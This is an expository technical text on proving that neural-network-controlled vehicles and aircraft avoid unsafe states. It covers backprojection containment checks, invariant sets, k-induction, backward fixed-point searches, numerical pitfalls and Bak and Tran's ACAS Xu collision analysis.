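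If this check fails, the controller or the proof needs changing. Lv and colleagues, who work with barrier functions, repair the controller and proof in a box around the new obstacle and keep the old ones elsewhere. They also check the steps that cross into and out of the box, since the proofs for the two regions don't by themselves cover a trajectory that moves between them. On four test systems with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded, in tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases.

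Removing an obstacle can also break the proof. Suppose C consists of two neighbouring obstacles, and a state inside the first leads into the second. The containment check allows this because both states are in C. After the first obstacle is removed, that state is outside the unsafe set but still leads into the second obstacle.

### Whether the computed set is really an over-approximation

Mathematically, the methods for computing P̄(C) guarantee that it contains P(C) within the domain, but the software that implements them uses rounded numbers. Dong and colleagues compute each edge of P̄(C) by solving a mixed-integer linear program, and they note that the result is subject to numerical tolerance. If the solver places an edge slightly too far inward, the computed set omits states that lead into C, and line 2 of the proof fails for those states.

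Rounding can also cause larger errors. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) points out that linear-programming solvers using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, may report that constraints have no solution when they do have one. In a backward search, that report would mean that no state leads into C, so the computed set would be empty and would automatically pass the check.

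According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), none of the floating-point verifiers that then claimed to settle every case gave a real guarantee. The paper suggests *directed rounding*, in which the solver rounds every intermediate result in the direction that keeps the bounds valid. This makes the computed set slightly larger, but never too small.

A correct bound on the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs on the vehicle, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular machines, misleading every verifier tested. Someone has to design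 such a network on purpose. For an ordinary controller the differences are probably tiny, but they still matter when the proof leaves no margin for error.

In exact arithmetic, the creeping network never reaches the obstacle. But a simulation in standard double precision, starting from 3, reaches x = 1, which is in C, at step 54, when the remaining gap is too small to represent.

A margin protects against small errors of this kind. Let C⁺ be C enlarged by a distance ε on every side, and require P̄(C⁺) ⊆ C. Every state outside C then has its computed next state more than ε away from C, so an error of up to ε in that step cannot carry the system in. The robot beside the cars passes with a margin of half a metre, because its next clearance is above 0.5 metres from any state outside C. The creeping network fails for every positive ε. (Errors in the sensors and in the model of the vehicle are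 usually much larger than rounding errors and need their own treatment.)

### Boundary points

Whether C includes its boundary can decide the result. Consider a vehicle that approaches an obstacle from the right by

x(t+1) = x − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

From 3, the system goes to 2, then to 1, and stays there. If C is the open interval (−1, 1), touching the obstacle is allowed, and no state to the right of C leads into it. If C is the closed interval [−1, 1], every state between 1 and 2 leads into C, and the check fails. Both results are correct because the two definitions of C differ on whether contact counts as a collision.

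Dong and colleagues first define the collision set with a strict inequality, which excludes the boundary, but use a non-strict one for the set they verify. The closed version suits the software better because linear and mixed-integer programs use non-strict inequalities. A solver given an open C will in practice work with its closed version. For the creeping network with C = (−1, 1), the solver would return P̄(C) = [−1, 1]. The check would fail because C does not contain the two end points, even though P(C) = C. Counting contact as a collision avoids this mismatch, but the engineer has to run the check for the closed set, since a proof for the open set does not apply to the closed one.

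### A start outside C

The lemma does not cover a system that starts inside C. This matters most when the engineer has made C too large. If C is the whole state space, the containment condition always holds, but the result applies to no starting state. With a smaller C, an engineer can sometimes make a failed check succeed by adding states to C, but the proof then no longer covers a system that starts in any of those states. Vehicles with momentum usually need C enlarged in this way, because a fast vehicle just outside the obstacle cannot stop in time.

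## Invariant sets and inductive invariants

Once the check passes, no trajectory that starts outside C enters it, so the states outside C form a positively invariant set. An engineer who enlarges C until the check passes is therefore looking for such a set. Control theorists have studied positively invariant sets since the early 1970s, but they usually start from the states in which a system should stay, rather than from the states it must not enter, as the containment condition does.

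### The containment condition from the safe side

A set S is *positively invariant* for the closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t)) if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. Rosolia (2021) gives the standard test in *CS159 Lecture 4 Supplementary Material*. S is positively invariant if and only if S ⊆ P(S), where P(S) is the backprojection set of S, called the predecessor set in control theory.

Biel proves this for linear systems in *Geometric Theory for Constrained Linear Systems*, but the argument works for any f. If some state of S is not in P(S), its next state is outside S, so S is not invariant. If every state of S is in P(S), one step from S always ends in S, and by induction so does any number of steps.

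Now let S be the complement of C. The link to the containment condition takes two lines:

1. Every state has exactly one next state, which is either in C or in S, so P(S) is the complement of P(C).
2. Taking complements reverses an inclusion, so S ⊆ P(S) exactly when P(C) ⊆ C.

The lemma of Dong and colleagues is therefore the old test applied to the complement of the collision set. Working with C instead of S is practical because an obstacle is usually small and S is everything else, so the states that need close analysis are mostly near the obstacle. The operating domain matters in line 1 because if a step can leave the domain, the next state may be in neither C nor S, and the two conditions are no longer equivalent.

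Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asked when a controller can keep an uncertain system in a given region forever. He called a region "strongly reachable" if some control law keeps the system there from every starting state in the region, whatever the disturbances. (The term is confusing today because it refers to staying in the region, not getting there.) He defined R(S) as the set of states in S from which some input keeps the next state in S for every disturbance, and showed that S is strongly reachable if and only if R(S) = S. This is again the condition that S lies within its own predecessor set, now with an input and a disturbance.

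The subject was already large by 1999, when Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* cited 178 works. Blanchini and Miani recall in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (2008) that researchers had abandoned these methods for a time because the computers of the day could not handle them. Their book also covers Nagumo's theorem, the continuous-time counterpart of the predecessor test.

### Every disturbance, some input

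Disturbances and a free choice of input lead to different kinds of invariance:

| Kind of invariance | What must hold for every state in S |
|---|---|
| Positive | the next state is in S |
| Robust | the next state is in S for every disturbance |
| Controlled | the next state is in S for some admissible input |
| Robust controlled | some admissible input keeps the next state in S for every disturbance |

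For the robot beside the parked cars, let S be the set of all clearances above zero. With the sound network, S is positively invariant, and it is robustly invariant if the wheels slip by at most 0.5 metres per second. If they can slip by up to 0.6 metres per second, neither S nor any smaller set of safe clearances is robustly invariant. A robot that starts with 2 metres of clearance and slips 0.6 metres inward every second hits a car on the seventh step.

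Controlled invariance does not establish that a particular controller is safe. S is controlled invariant because the robot can always be commanded not to move sideways, but the faulty network never gives that command and moves the robot 5 centimetres closer every second.

In robust controlled invariance, the order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose the robot must keep its clearance between 1.9 and 2.1 metres while its wheels slip by up to 0.25 metres either way. A controller given each slip in advance could cancel it, but a real controller has to choose its action before the slip occurs. The possible next clearances then span 0.5 metres, and the strip is only 0.2 metres wide, so it is not robust controlled invariant.

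These conditions can also be stated in terms of C. S is robustly invariant exactly when C contains prev_A(C), the set of states that *may* enter C. S is controlled invariant exactly when C contains every state from which *all* admissible inputs lead into C. The backreachable set R(C) of Rober and colleagues is usually larger than this last set, because it includes every state from which at least one admissible input leads into C. If R(C) lies within C, the system is safe under any controller that respects the input limits, including a faulty one. R(C) rarely lies within C for a useful vehicle, and for the robot it extends to a clearance of 2 metres.

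### The maximal invariant set

A safe region that is not invariant may still contain an invariant set. In one of Biel's examples, the next state of (x₁, x₂) is (0.5x₁, x₁ − 0.5x₂), and the safe region is the square where both coordinates are between −10 and 10. The square is not positively invariant, because the system goes from (10, −10) to (5, 15). The states that leave the square at the next step form triangles at two opposite corners, which together make up an eighth of its area. The rest of the square is positively invariant, so a system that starts there stays there forever.

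The remaining part of the square is its *maximal invariant set*, the largest invariant set within the safe states. This set always exists, although it may be empty. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) point out in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that the union of invariant sets is also invariant, because a system that starts in one of them can stay in it. The maximal set is therefore the union of all the invariant sets in the safe region.

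For a fixed closed loop, the maximal safe invariant set consists of the states from which the system stays safe forever, because the states along a safe trajectory form an invariant set. Kerrigan (2000), in *Robust constraint satisfaction*, states the general principle that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts inside an invariant set. So if a system is safe, a proof by invariance exists in principle. The difficulty is finding a suitable set and describing it simply enough to check.

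The intersection of two positively invariant sets is positively invariant, but the intersection of two controlled invariant sets may not be controlled invariant. Suppose that a machine at position 0 must move to −1 or 1, and from either of those must return to 0. It can avoid −1 forever by alternating between 0 and 1, and it can avoid 1 forever by alternating between 0 and −1, so {0, 1} and {0, −1} are both controlled invariant. Their intersection {0} is not, because the machine must leave 0, so it cannot avoid both −1 and 1. This problem does not arise with a fixed controller, so if one proof shows that the controller avoids one obstacle and another shows that it avoids a second, the system avoids both from any starting state that both proofs cover.

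Controlled invariant sets also extend a finite plan to an infinite one. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A plan that is safe for ten steps may leave no safe eleventh step. In Rosolia's slides, the plan must therefore end in a controlled invariant set. After one step, the controller can drop the plan's first input and add an input at the end that keeps the system in the final set. The new plan is safe and has the same length, so by induction the controller always has a safe plan.

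The maximal robust controlled invariant set also determines which controllers are safe. According to Rungger and Tabuada, any controller that satisfies the constraints forever must choose inputs that keep the next state in this set, whatever the disturbance. They called computing the set an open problem for most types of constraints, even for linear systems. An outer approximation, however close, is in general not invariant and does not yield a safe controller. Their first method avoids this problem by relaxing the limits on states and inputs by an arbitrarily small amount, and their second computes an invariant set that approximates the maximal one from inside.

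### Invariant sets for a partly learned model

In the examples so far, the neural network has been the controller. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead use a network as part of the model of the physical system. The next state is f₀(x, u) + f_NN(x, u), where f₀ is a conventional model and the network f_NN, called a *residual model*, corrects the error in f₀. The controller can choose any admissible input. Ye and colleagues use unions of boxes to approximate the maximal controlled invariant set from inside and outside.

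The inner computation starts with the whole operating domain as the candidate set and removes boxes from it. A box may stay only if the algorithm finds a single input that sends every state in the box into the candidate. There are infinitely many inputs to try, so the method reduces them to a finite number:

1. It bounds the next state over the box by expressions that are linear in the input, using a Taylor expansion for f₀ and straight-line bounds on the neurons for the network. For each input, the possible next states then lie in a box whose edges shift linearly as the input changes.
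2. This box can start or stop fitting inside the candidate only when one of its edges lines up with an edge of a box in the candidate. With two inputs, each such event is a line in the plane of inputs, and the lines cut the plane into finitely many regions.
3. It tests one input from each region, because all the inputs in a region give the same answer.

If no input works, the algorithm halves the box and tests the halves, discarding boxes that fail at a chosen minimum size. Each removal shrinks the candidate, so the algorithm retests the remaining boxes until nothing changes. Every remaining box then has an input that keeps the system in the final set, which is therefore controlled invariant. If no boxes remain, an invariant set may still exist at a finer resolution. A separate algorithm finds boxes that certainly lie outside the maximal set, and the rest of the domain stays undecided.

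Ye and colleagues tried this on a car 2 metres wide that has to stay in a 3.5-metre lane at 6 metres per second. A small network, with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, replaced the car's whole model. With steering angles of up to 5 degrees either way, the inner computation took between 0.35 seconds at the coarsest resolution and 3.81 seconds at the finest. In a second example, an agent had to steer through a turbulent flow without leaving a square, and a network with three layers of 256 neurons had learned the flow. The computation took 79.5 seconds with 1,024 cells along each axis and 2,056 seconds with 4,096. In both examples, the undecided region shrank as the boxes got smaller.

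Both systems have only two state variables, while the quadrotor of Rober and colleagues has six. A grid with 32 cells along each axis has about a thousand cells in two dimensions but over a billion in six. The algorithm can keep large boxes where the test is easy, but the boundary of the set will still need many small ones.

The result also applies only to the learned model. Ye and colleagues leave robust invariance, which could account for the network's prediction errors, to future work. As with the faulty robot, the set guarantees that a safe input exists but not that a given controller will apply it. One remedy is a *safety filter*, which replaces any command that would take the system out of the invariant set. The filter could check commands against the regions of working inputs that the algorithm finds for each box.

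### The same proof for programs

Computer scientists use the same induction to prove that a program never enters a bad state. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, apply it to systems with neural controllers. To prove that every reachable state satisfies a property *Safe*, one finds a property *Inv* such that:

1. every initial state satisfies *Inv*
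2. if a state satisfies *Inv*, so does every possible next state
3. every state that satisfies *Inv* also satisfies *Safe*

Condition 1 is the base case of the induction and condition 2 is the inductive step. Together with condition 3, they imply that the system is safe. A property that meets conditions 1 and 2 is an *inductive invariant*.

The two fields use the word "invariant" differently. In program verification, an invariant is any property that holds in all reachable states. It need not satisfy condition 2, because an unreachable state may satisfy the property and have a next state that does not. In control theory, a positively invariant set corresponds to a property that satisfies condition 2. Computer scientists call such a property *inductive*. The set need not contain the initial states.

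To put the three conditions in terms of unsafe states, let U be the set of states that violate *Inv*. (From here on, U no longer denotes the set of control inputs.) The conditions become:

- C ⊆ U
- P(U) ⊆ U
- no initial state is in U

If such a U exists, the system never enters C. The containment lemma is the special case U = C. An over-approximation P̄ is enough to prove the middle condition, since P̄(U) ⊆ U implies P(U) ⊆ U.

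A braking car shows why U often has to be larger than C. The car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres closer in the next second, where v is a whole number. It brakes as hard as it can, so v falls by 1 every second until the car stops. C contains the states with d ≤ 0. The containment condition fails for C because a car 2 metres from the wall with v = 3 is outside C but hits the wall within a second.

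The car needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop, so let U contain every state with d ≤ v(v + 1)/2. This includes all of C. A moving car outside U has d > v(v + 1)/2, and after one second its distance is

d − v > v(v + 1)/2 − v = (v − 1)v/2

The right-hand side is the stopping distance at the new speed v − 1, so the car is still outside U. A stationary car outside U also stays outside. Hence P(U) ⊆ U, and a car that starts outside U is safe. With v = 3, a car 7 metres from the wall stops 1 metre short of it, while a car 6 metres away just reaches it. Every state in U eventually leads to a collision, so here the complement of U is the maximal invariant set.

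### A property that is true but not inductive

Zhou and Tripakis illustrate the difference between invariants and inductive invariants with a counter. Its state s is an integer that starts at 0. If s is 3, the next state is 0, and otherwise it is s + 1. The counter therefore cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 forever.

The property that s is never 5 is true but not inductive, because 4 satisfies it and the next state after 4 is 5. In terms of sets, C = {5} and P(C) = {4}, so the containment condition fails. Tighter bounds would not remove the state 4 as an exception, because it really does lead to 5, even though the counter never reaches 4.

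The repair is *strengthening*, which means proving a narrower property that does satisfy the inductive step. Here 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 works: 0, 1 and 2 go to the next number, and 3 goes to 0. Other candidates fail for different reasons:

| Candidate | Holds at the start | Preserved by every step | Excludes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≠ 5 | yes | no | yes |
| s ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no |
| s ≥ 6 | no | yes | yes |
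| 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 | yes | yes | yes |

A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction because it also gives each step a stronger assumption. Assuming 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 rules out 4 as the current state, whereas assuming only s ≠ 5 does not.

Usually more than one inductive invariant proves the property. The smallest is the set of reachable states, here 0 to 3. The largest is the maximal invariant set, here every integer except 4 and 5, because no state leads to 4 and only 4 leads to 5. Every other inductive invariant that proves the property lies between these two sets. Having a choice helps when the controller is a neural network, because an engineer can look for a set with a simple shape whose boundary the system does not approach too closely.

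Zhou and Tripakis also use a network to control the counter. A negative output adds 1 to s, and any other output resets s to 0. In one version, the network gives the right output for s from 0 to 3 but may output either −1 or 1 for any other s. The invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 still holds, and proving it requires checking the network at only four inputs. With a good invariant, the proof can thus avoid states on which the network was not trained.

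### Assuming more than one safe step

Strengthening requires somebody, or some algorithm, to find the narrower property. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck proposed an alternative in 2000, called *k-induction*, which keeps the original property but assumes it for several steps in a row. The proof has two parts:

- From every initial state, the property holds at times 0, 1, …, k − 1.
- Whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

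With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. For the counter, k = 2 is enough. The base case holds because the counter's first two states are 0 and 1. The inductive step could fail only if two consecutive states other than 5 were followed by 5. The second of them would have to be 4, but 4 has no predecessor, since 3 goes to 0. So the inductive step holds, and s is never 5.

For a closed loop in which each state has one next state, k-induction is a form of strengthening. Write Pⁱ(C) for the states that are in C after i steps. The inductive step then amounts to

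Pᵏ(C) ⊆ C ∪ P(C) ∪ … ∪ Pᵏ⁻¹(C)

Let U be the right-hand side. Its predecessor set is P(C) ∪ … ∪ Pᵏ(C), which lies within U by this condition. By the base case, U contains no initial state. All three conditions on U therefore hold. For the counter with k = 2, U = {4, 5}, the smallest set that satisfies them.

The braking car also passes the check if it has a top speed. When v is at most 5, k = 6 is enough, because a car that has avoided the wall for six consecutive states has already stopped. With k = 5 the check fails, because a car that starts 15 metres from the wall at top speed reaches it after exactly five steps.

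In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) train barrier functions for neural controllers and relax the usual one-step condition to a k-step version. This reduced the computation needed for verification by 25% on average across four standard control problems. The reduction is not guaranteed, because a k-step condition involves k successive evaluations of the controller, and errors in the bounds can build up with each one.

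### When a larger k does not help

No choice of k makes a false property provable, because the base case fails once k is large enough to include the violation. Some true properties also cannot be proved by k-induction for any k.

One cause is a loop among unreachable states. Suppose the counter sometimes sticks and keeps its value for a step. It can stay at 4 for any number of steps before going to 5, so for every k there is a sequence of k states other than 5 followed by 5. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck dealt with loops by considering only sequences without repeated states. This is sound because the shortest route to a violation never visits a state twice. With this restriction, k = 2 works again for the sticking counter. In any system with finitely many states, k-induction then proves every true property if k is large enough.

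With infinitely many states, the restriction may not be enough. The original counter never reaches −1, but for every k, the k different states −k − 1, −k, …, −2 lead to −1, so the proof fails for every k. Strengthening the property to s ≥ 0 makes the proof immediate. Even with finitely many states, the restriction may not help much in practice, because k may have to be large. In an 8-bit register, where adding 1 to 127 gives −128, the longest route to −1 starts at 4 and has 251 states before −1, so the proof needs k = 252.

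Physical systems usually have continuous states, so the problem can occur even in a small region. Suppose a closed loop doubles x at every step, the unsafe set is C = {x : x ≥ 1}, and the system starts at x = −1. The system moves away from C forever, but k-induction fails for every k, because the k successive states from 1/2ᵏ to 1/2 are all outside C and the next state, 1, is in C. One-step induction works with the larger set U = {x : x > 0}, because U contains C, the system starts outside U, and no state outside U leads into it.

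## Growing the unsafe set backward until it stops growing

So far, each strengthened set U has come from someone who already understood the system. For the braking car, it came from the stopping-distance formula. A computer can often find U without such a formula by starting from C and repeatedly adding the states that lead into the current set.

### Why momentum defeats the one-step check

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and approaching it at v metres per second. The car in the earlier example kept its speed for a whole second at a time, but this one slows down continuously, by at most 1 metre per second every second. Under full braking, it travels v − 0.5 metres in the next second and ends with speed v − 1. If v is below 1, it stops within the second, after v²/2 metres. Rober and colleagues use the same dynamics as a test problem called the *double integrator*, in which the input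 changes the speed and the speed changes the position.

C again contains the states with d ≤ 0. A car 1 metre from the wall at 5 metres per second is outside C, but full braking only shortens its travel in the next second from 5 metres to 4.5, so it hits the wall. No controller could prevent this, so the containment condition P(C) ⊆ C fails for every controller. The robot beside the parked cars did not have this problem because its input set its displacement directly, so it carried no speed from one step to the next.

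The quadrotor of Rober and colleagues passed the one-step check even though its model is three double integrators, one for each axis. This may be because their obstacle set contains only states in which the quadrotor is within 1 unit of the obstacle's centre along each axis *and* has a speed of at most 1 along each axis. A quadrotor flying through the middle of the obstacle at a speed of 3 is outside this set, so the proof does not exclude fast collisions.

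### Working backward from the wall

Suppose the controller brakes fully until the car stands still. At 5 metres per second, the car enters C in one step if d ≤ 4.5. If it starts farther away, it has slowed to 4 metres per second after one second and travels another 3.5 metres in the next, so it enters C within two steps if d ≤ 8. Continuing in this way gives the critical distance, at or below which the car hits the wall:

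| Backward steps | Distance added (m) | Critical distance at 5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 12.5 |

The sixth step adds nothing because the car has already stopped. If 5 metres per second is the top speed, the critical distances for all lower speeds have settled by then too, and the result is

U = {(d, v) : d ≤ v²/2}

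This set passes the check that C failed. A car outside U has d > v²/2. If v is at least 1, its distance after one second is

d − (v − 0.5) > v²/2 − v + 0.5 = (v − 1)²/2

which is the critical distance at its new speed, so it is still outside U. If v is below 1, the car stops before it reaches the wall. The car also stays clear of the wall between the whole seconds, because it never moves away from the wall and so is closest to it at the end of each second.

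A trained network may brake less hard. If it brakes at 0.8 metres per second every second, the critical distance at 5 metres per second grows from 4.6 to 8.4, 11.4, 13.6, 15, 15.6 and finally 15.625 metres, which is v²/1.6. A car 13 metres from the wall is therefore safe under full braking but crashes under this controller. The old set {d ≤ v²/2} fails the check because, after one second, this car is 8.4 metres from the wall at a speed of 4.2 metres per second and needs 8.82 metres to stop even under full braking. So the engineer has to compute U for the car's actual controller.

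### The algorithm and its proof

The general procedure, called *backward fixed-point iteration*, is:

1. Start with U₀ = C.
2. Compute P(Uₖ), the states that lead into Uₖ in one step.
3. If P(Uₖ) ⊆ Uₖ, stop and let U = Uₖ. Otherwise let Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ P(Uₖ) and return to line 2.

The final set U is a *fixed point* because adding its predecessors leaves it unchanged. The procedure stops when P(U) ⊆ U, so no step can lead from outside U to inside it. U contains C because the procedure starts from C and never removes a state. By induction, a system that starts outside U never enters C.

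With exact sets, every starting state in U leads to C after some number of steps, and no starting state outside U ever does. An engineer interested only in particular starting states can stop growing the set as soon as it contains one of them. With over-approximations P̄(Uₖ), a fixed point still proves that every start outside it is safe, but a start inside it may also be safe.

### When the search does not stop

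In a system with finitely many states, every round except the last adds at least one state, so the search must end. With continuous states, it may not end. If the car has no top speed, then after k rounds the critical distances are final only for speeds up to k, and the next round adds states with higher speeds. The search also never ends for the system that doubles x at every step, with C = {x : x ≥ 1}. It produces the sets x ≥ 1/2, x ≥ 1/4, x ≥ 1/8 and so on, even though all the states it adds lie between 0 and 1.

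Over-approximation can force the search to stop. One way is to divide the line into cells a quarter of a unit wide and add a whole cell whenever a predecessor set touches it. On the doubling system, the search then goes from x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 0.5, x ≥ 0.25 and x ≥ 0. Every state that leads into x ≥ 0 is already in that set, so the search stops, and a system that starts at −1 is safe. If finitely many cells cover the whole operating domain, the search takes at most one round per cell. But if the cells are coarse, the enlarged set may include starting states, and the search then stops without proving anything.

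Over-approximation can also keep a search running when it would otherwise stop. Suppose every round overestimates the critical distance by 1 centimetre. After one round, the computed set includes a car 1 centimetre from the wall, even though the car is not moving. The next round adds a stationary car 2 centimetres away, because it appears to reach the set just computed. After 100 rounds the set includes a stationary car 1 metre from the wall, and the set keeps growing. The remedy is to use exact bounds for stationary cars, or a controller that backs away from the wall by more than the error.

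No algorithm can settle every case, because a neural network that receives its own outputs as its next inputs can carry out any computation, as Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s. Their neurons clip a number to the range from 0 to 1, which a ReLU network can do by computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The network stores a whole string of bits in one number q, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. Clipping 4q − 2 gives the first bit. The network can add a bit at the front by dividing q by 4 and adding a constant, or remove the first bit by multiplying q by 4 and subtracting a constant. Two such numbers are enough to serve as the memory of a general computer.

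Let C be the set of states in which the computation has finished. An algorithm that always determined whether the closed loop enters C would also determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved this impossible, so the problem is *undecidable*. For these networks, if a start leads to C, an exact search detects this after finitely many rounds, so the search can run forever only if the start is safe.

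The construction needs numbers with unlimited precision, and a little sensor noise would destroy the stored bits. For real vehicles, the number of rounds and the complexity of the sets are probably bigger obstacles. In DRIP, a method by Everett and colleagues that repeatedly tightens its bounds, the upper limit on the number of faces of the computed set grows exponentially with the number of backward steps.

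### A trap when computing several steps at once

A tool can over-approximate the backward sets in two ways. It can compute each set from the previous computed set, so that errors build up, or it can encode all k steps together and directly compute which states reach C after k steps. Rober and colleagues call these approaches *concrete* and *symbolic*. For a double integrator controlled by a small network, they measured how much the computed area exceeded the area of the smallest box around the true set. At the last step, the excess was 24.5 times that box's area for an earlier algorithm that worked one step at a time, and 4.68 times for a new one that kept the constraints from all the steps.

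Either approach is sound for a fixed horizon, and Akinwande and colleagues use both this way. For unbounded time, soundness depends on which approach produced the sets.

Let B₀ = C, and let each computed set Bᵢ₊₁ contain every state that leads into Bᵢ. Dong and colleagues compute their sets this way, treating each one as the collision set for the next step. Suppose Bₖ adds nothing new, so it lies in the union U of B₀, …, Bₖ₋₁. Any state that leads into U leads into one of these sets Bᵢ, so it lies in Bᵢ₊₁. Bᵢ₊₁ also lies in U, by assumption if it is Bₖ and by the definition of U otherwise. Hence P(U) ⊆ U, and a system that starts outside U is safe forever.

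The same stopping rule is unsound if the tool computes each set directly as the k-step predecessors of C. Suppose C = {0} and the system has four states, where 3 goes to 2, 2 goes to 1, 1 goes to 0, and 0 stays at 0.

| Steps | States that are in C after this many steps | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | {0} |
| 1 | {0, 1} | {0, 1, 2} |
| 2 | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | not computed |

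Every computed set is a valid over-approximation, and the two-step set adds no states to the earlier ones. A tool that stopped there would classify state 3 as safe, but the system goes from 3 to 0 in three steps. State 2 was in the one-step set only because that set was too large. It belonged in the two-step set, but by then it was no longer new, and the tool had never computed the states that lead into it. A tool working one step at a time would have had to include the predecessors of {0, 1, 2}, so it would have found state 3.

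An appendix by Rober and colleagues comes close to this mistake. According to their lemma, if a later computed set lies within an earlier "concrete set", then the sets computed up to that point contain all further backprojection sets. The lemma is correct if "concrete" means exact, as their notation and proof suggest. Elsewhere, they use the word for an over-approximation computed one step at a time, and under that definition the four-state system is a counterexample.

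The set C itself is always exact, so it is safe to stop when a directly computed k-step set lies within C. This doesn't help with the car, because a car that is in the wall stays there. Each exact backward set therefore contains the one before it, and a later set can lie within C only if the first one did.

A more useful repair is to keep the tighter, directly computed sets, take their union as a candidate U, and then run a separate one-step check that P̄(U) ⊆ U. The candidate can come from any method, because the check alone supplies the inductive step. In the four-state system, the candidate {0, 1, 2} fails the check because state 3 leads into it but is not in it.

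### Bak and Tran's search on ACAS Xu

Aircraft have the car's problem on a larger scale, and the best-known backward search on a learned controller concerns ACAS Xu, an aircraft system in the ACAS X family. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), another member, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories and is meant to replace TCAS II, the current system. Both ACAS X systems score every possible advisory for the current encounter and issue the best-scoring one.

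According to *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), the original tables for the early prototype of ACAS Xu took up hundreds of gigabytes. Coarser sampling reduced them to 2 gigabytes, and the 45 neural networks reduced them to 5 megabytes. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Once a second, the system selects a network based on the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine possible values). The network then advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or outputs "clear of conflict", in which case the aircraft flies straight on.

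Even in a strong turn, an aircraft takes 30 seconds to change its heading by 90 degrees, and the two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second. Many states far outside the 500-foot unsafe circle therefore lead to a collision, and a backward search has to cover dozens of steps.

Bak and Tran made the search manageable by *state quantization*, which means rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell, so a program can find the advisory by running the network once, without analysing its neurons. In the first attempt, the cells were 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, the program did the following:

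1. It assumed that the aircraft had followed a particular advisory during the last second and moved the whole set of states back by one second. This step is exact because the motion is linear while the advisory stays the same.
2. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, it ran the corresponding network in every grid cell that the earlier set touched. It kept the cells in which the network really gave the advisory assumed in line 1.
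3. It repeated the process from the states in those cells.

A branch of the search ended when no predecessors were left or when it reached an initial state, in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and so outside the system's range. If every branch runs out of predecessors without reaching an initial state, no encounter in the quantized system, whatever its length, ends in a collision. This is because the backward search would have visited every state of an encounter that ended in a collision, including its initial state.

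This stopping rule is stricter than that of the fixed-point iteration, which stops when no *new* predecessors appear. In the four-state system, 0 is its own predecessor, so the predecessors never run out, even though the fixed-point iteration stops once it has all four states. Bak and Tran say in a footnote that infinite paths that never include an initial state could exist in theory, but that they did not observe any. Such a path would keep the program running but could not lead to a false proof of safety.

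When the search reached an initial state, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft did not collide, they halved the grid sizes in turn and searched again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the quantized system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

In one of the collisions found this way, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but less than a minute later the two were 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case. In another, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second, and the aircraft collided after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the intruder's bearing had wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees and the advisory had switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and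 Tran think this jump in the input probably caused the collision. Rober and colleagues' robot had a similar fault, because its heading jumped between 0 and 2π.

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the quantized system safe using cells half as wide in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, with the slowest piece taking 63 seconds. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search failed and led them to the collision at 964 feet per second mentioned earlier.

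The restricted proof covers only a controller that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran point out that one could build the rounding into the aircraft, though this would make the advisories slightly worse. Their model also checks for collisions only once a second. At the highest closing speeds, the aircraft could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide unsafe circle between two checks. The collisions they found do occur in the model, but the safety proof would need larger sets that also cover the time between checks.

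### Other work on these networks

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) verified two simpler open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. According to Bak and Tran, its forward analysis of the horizontal system took 227 processor-hours with both aircraft at fixed speeds. For the same speeds, their own search proved the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds on their server, which is at most about two processor-hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which does not round the inputs and can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

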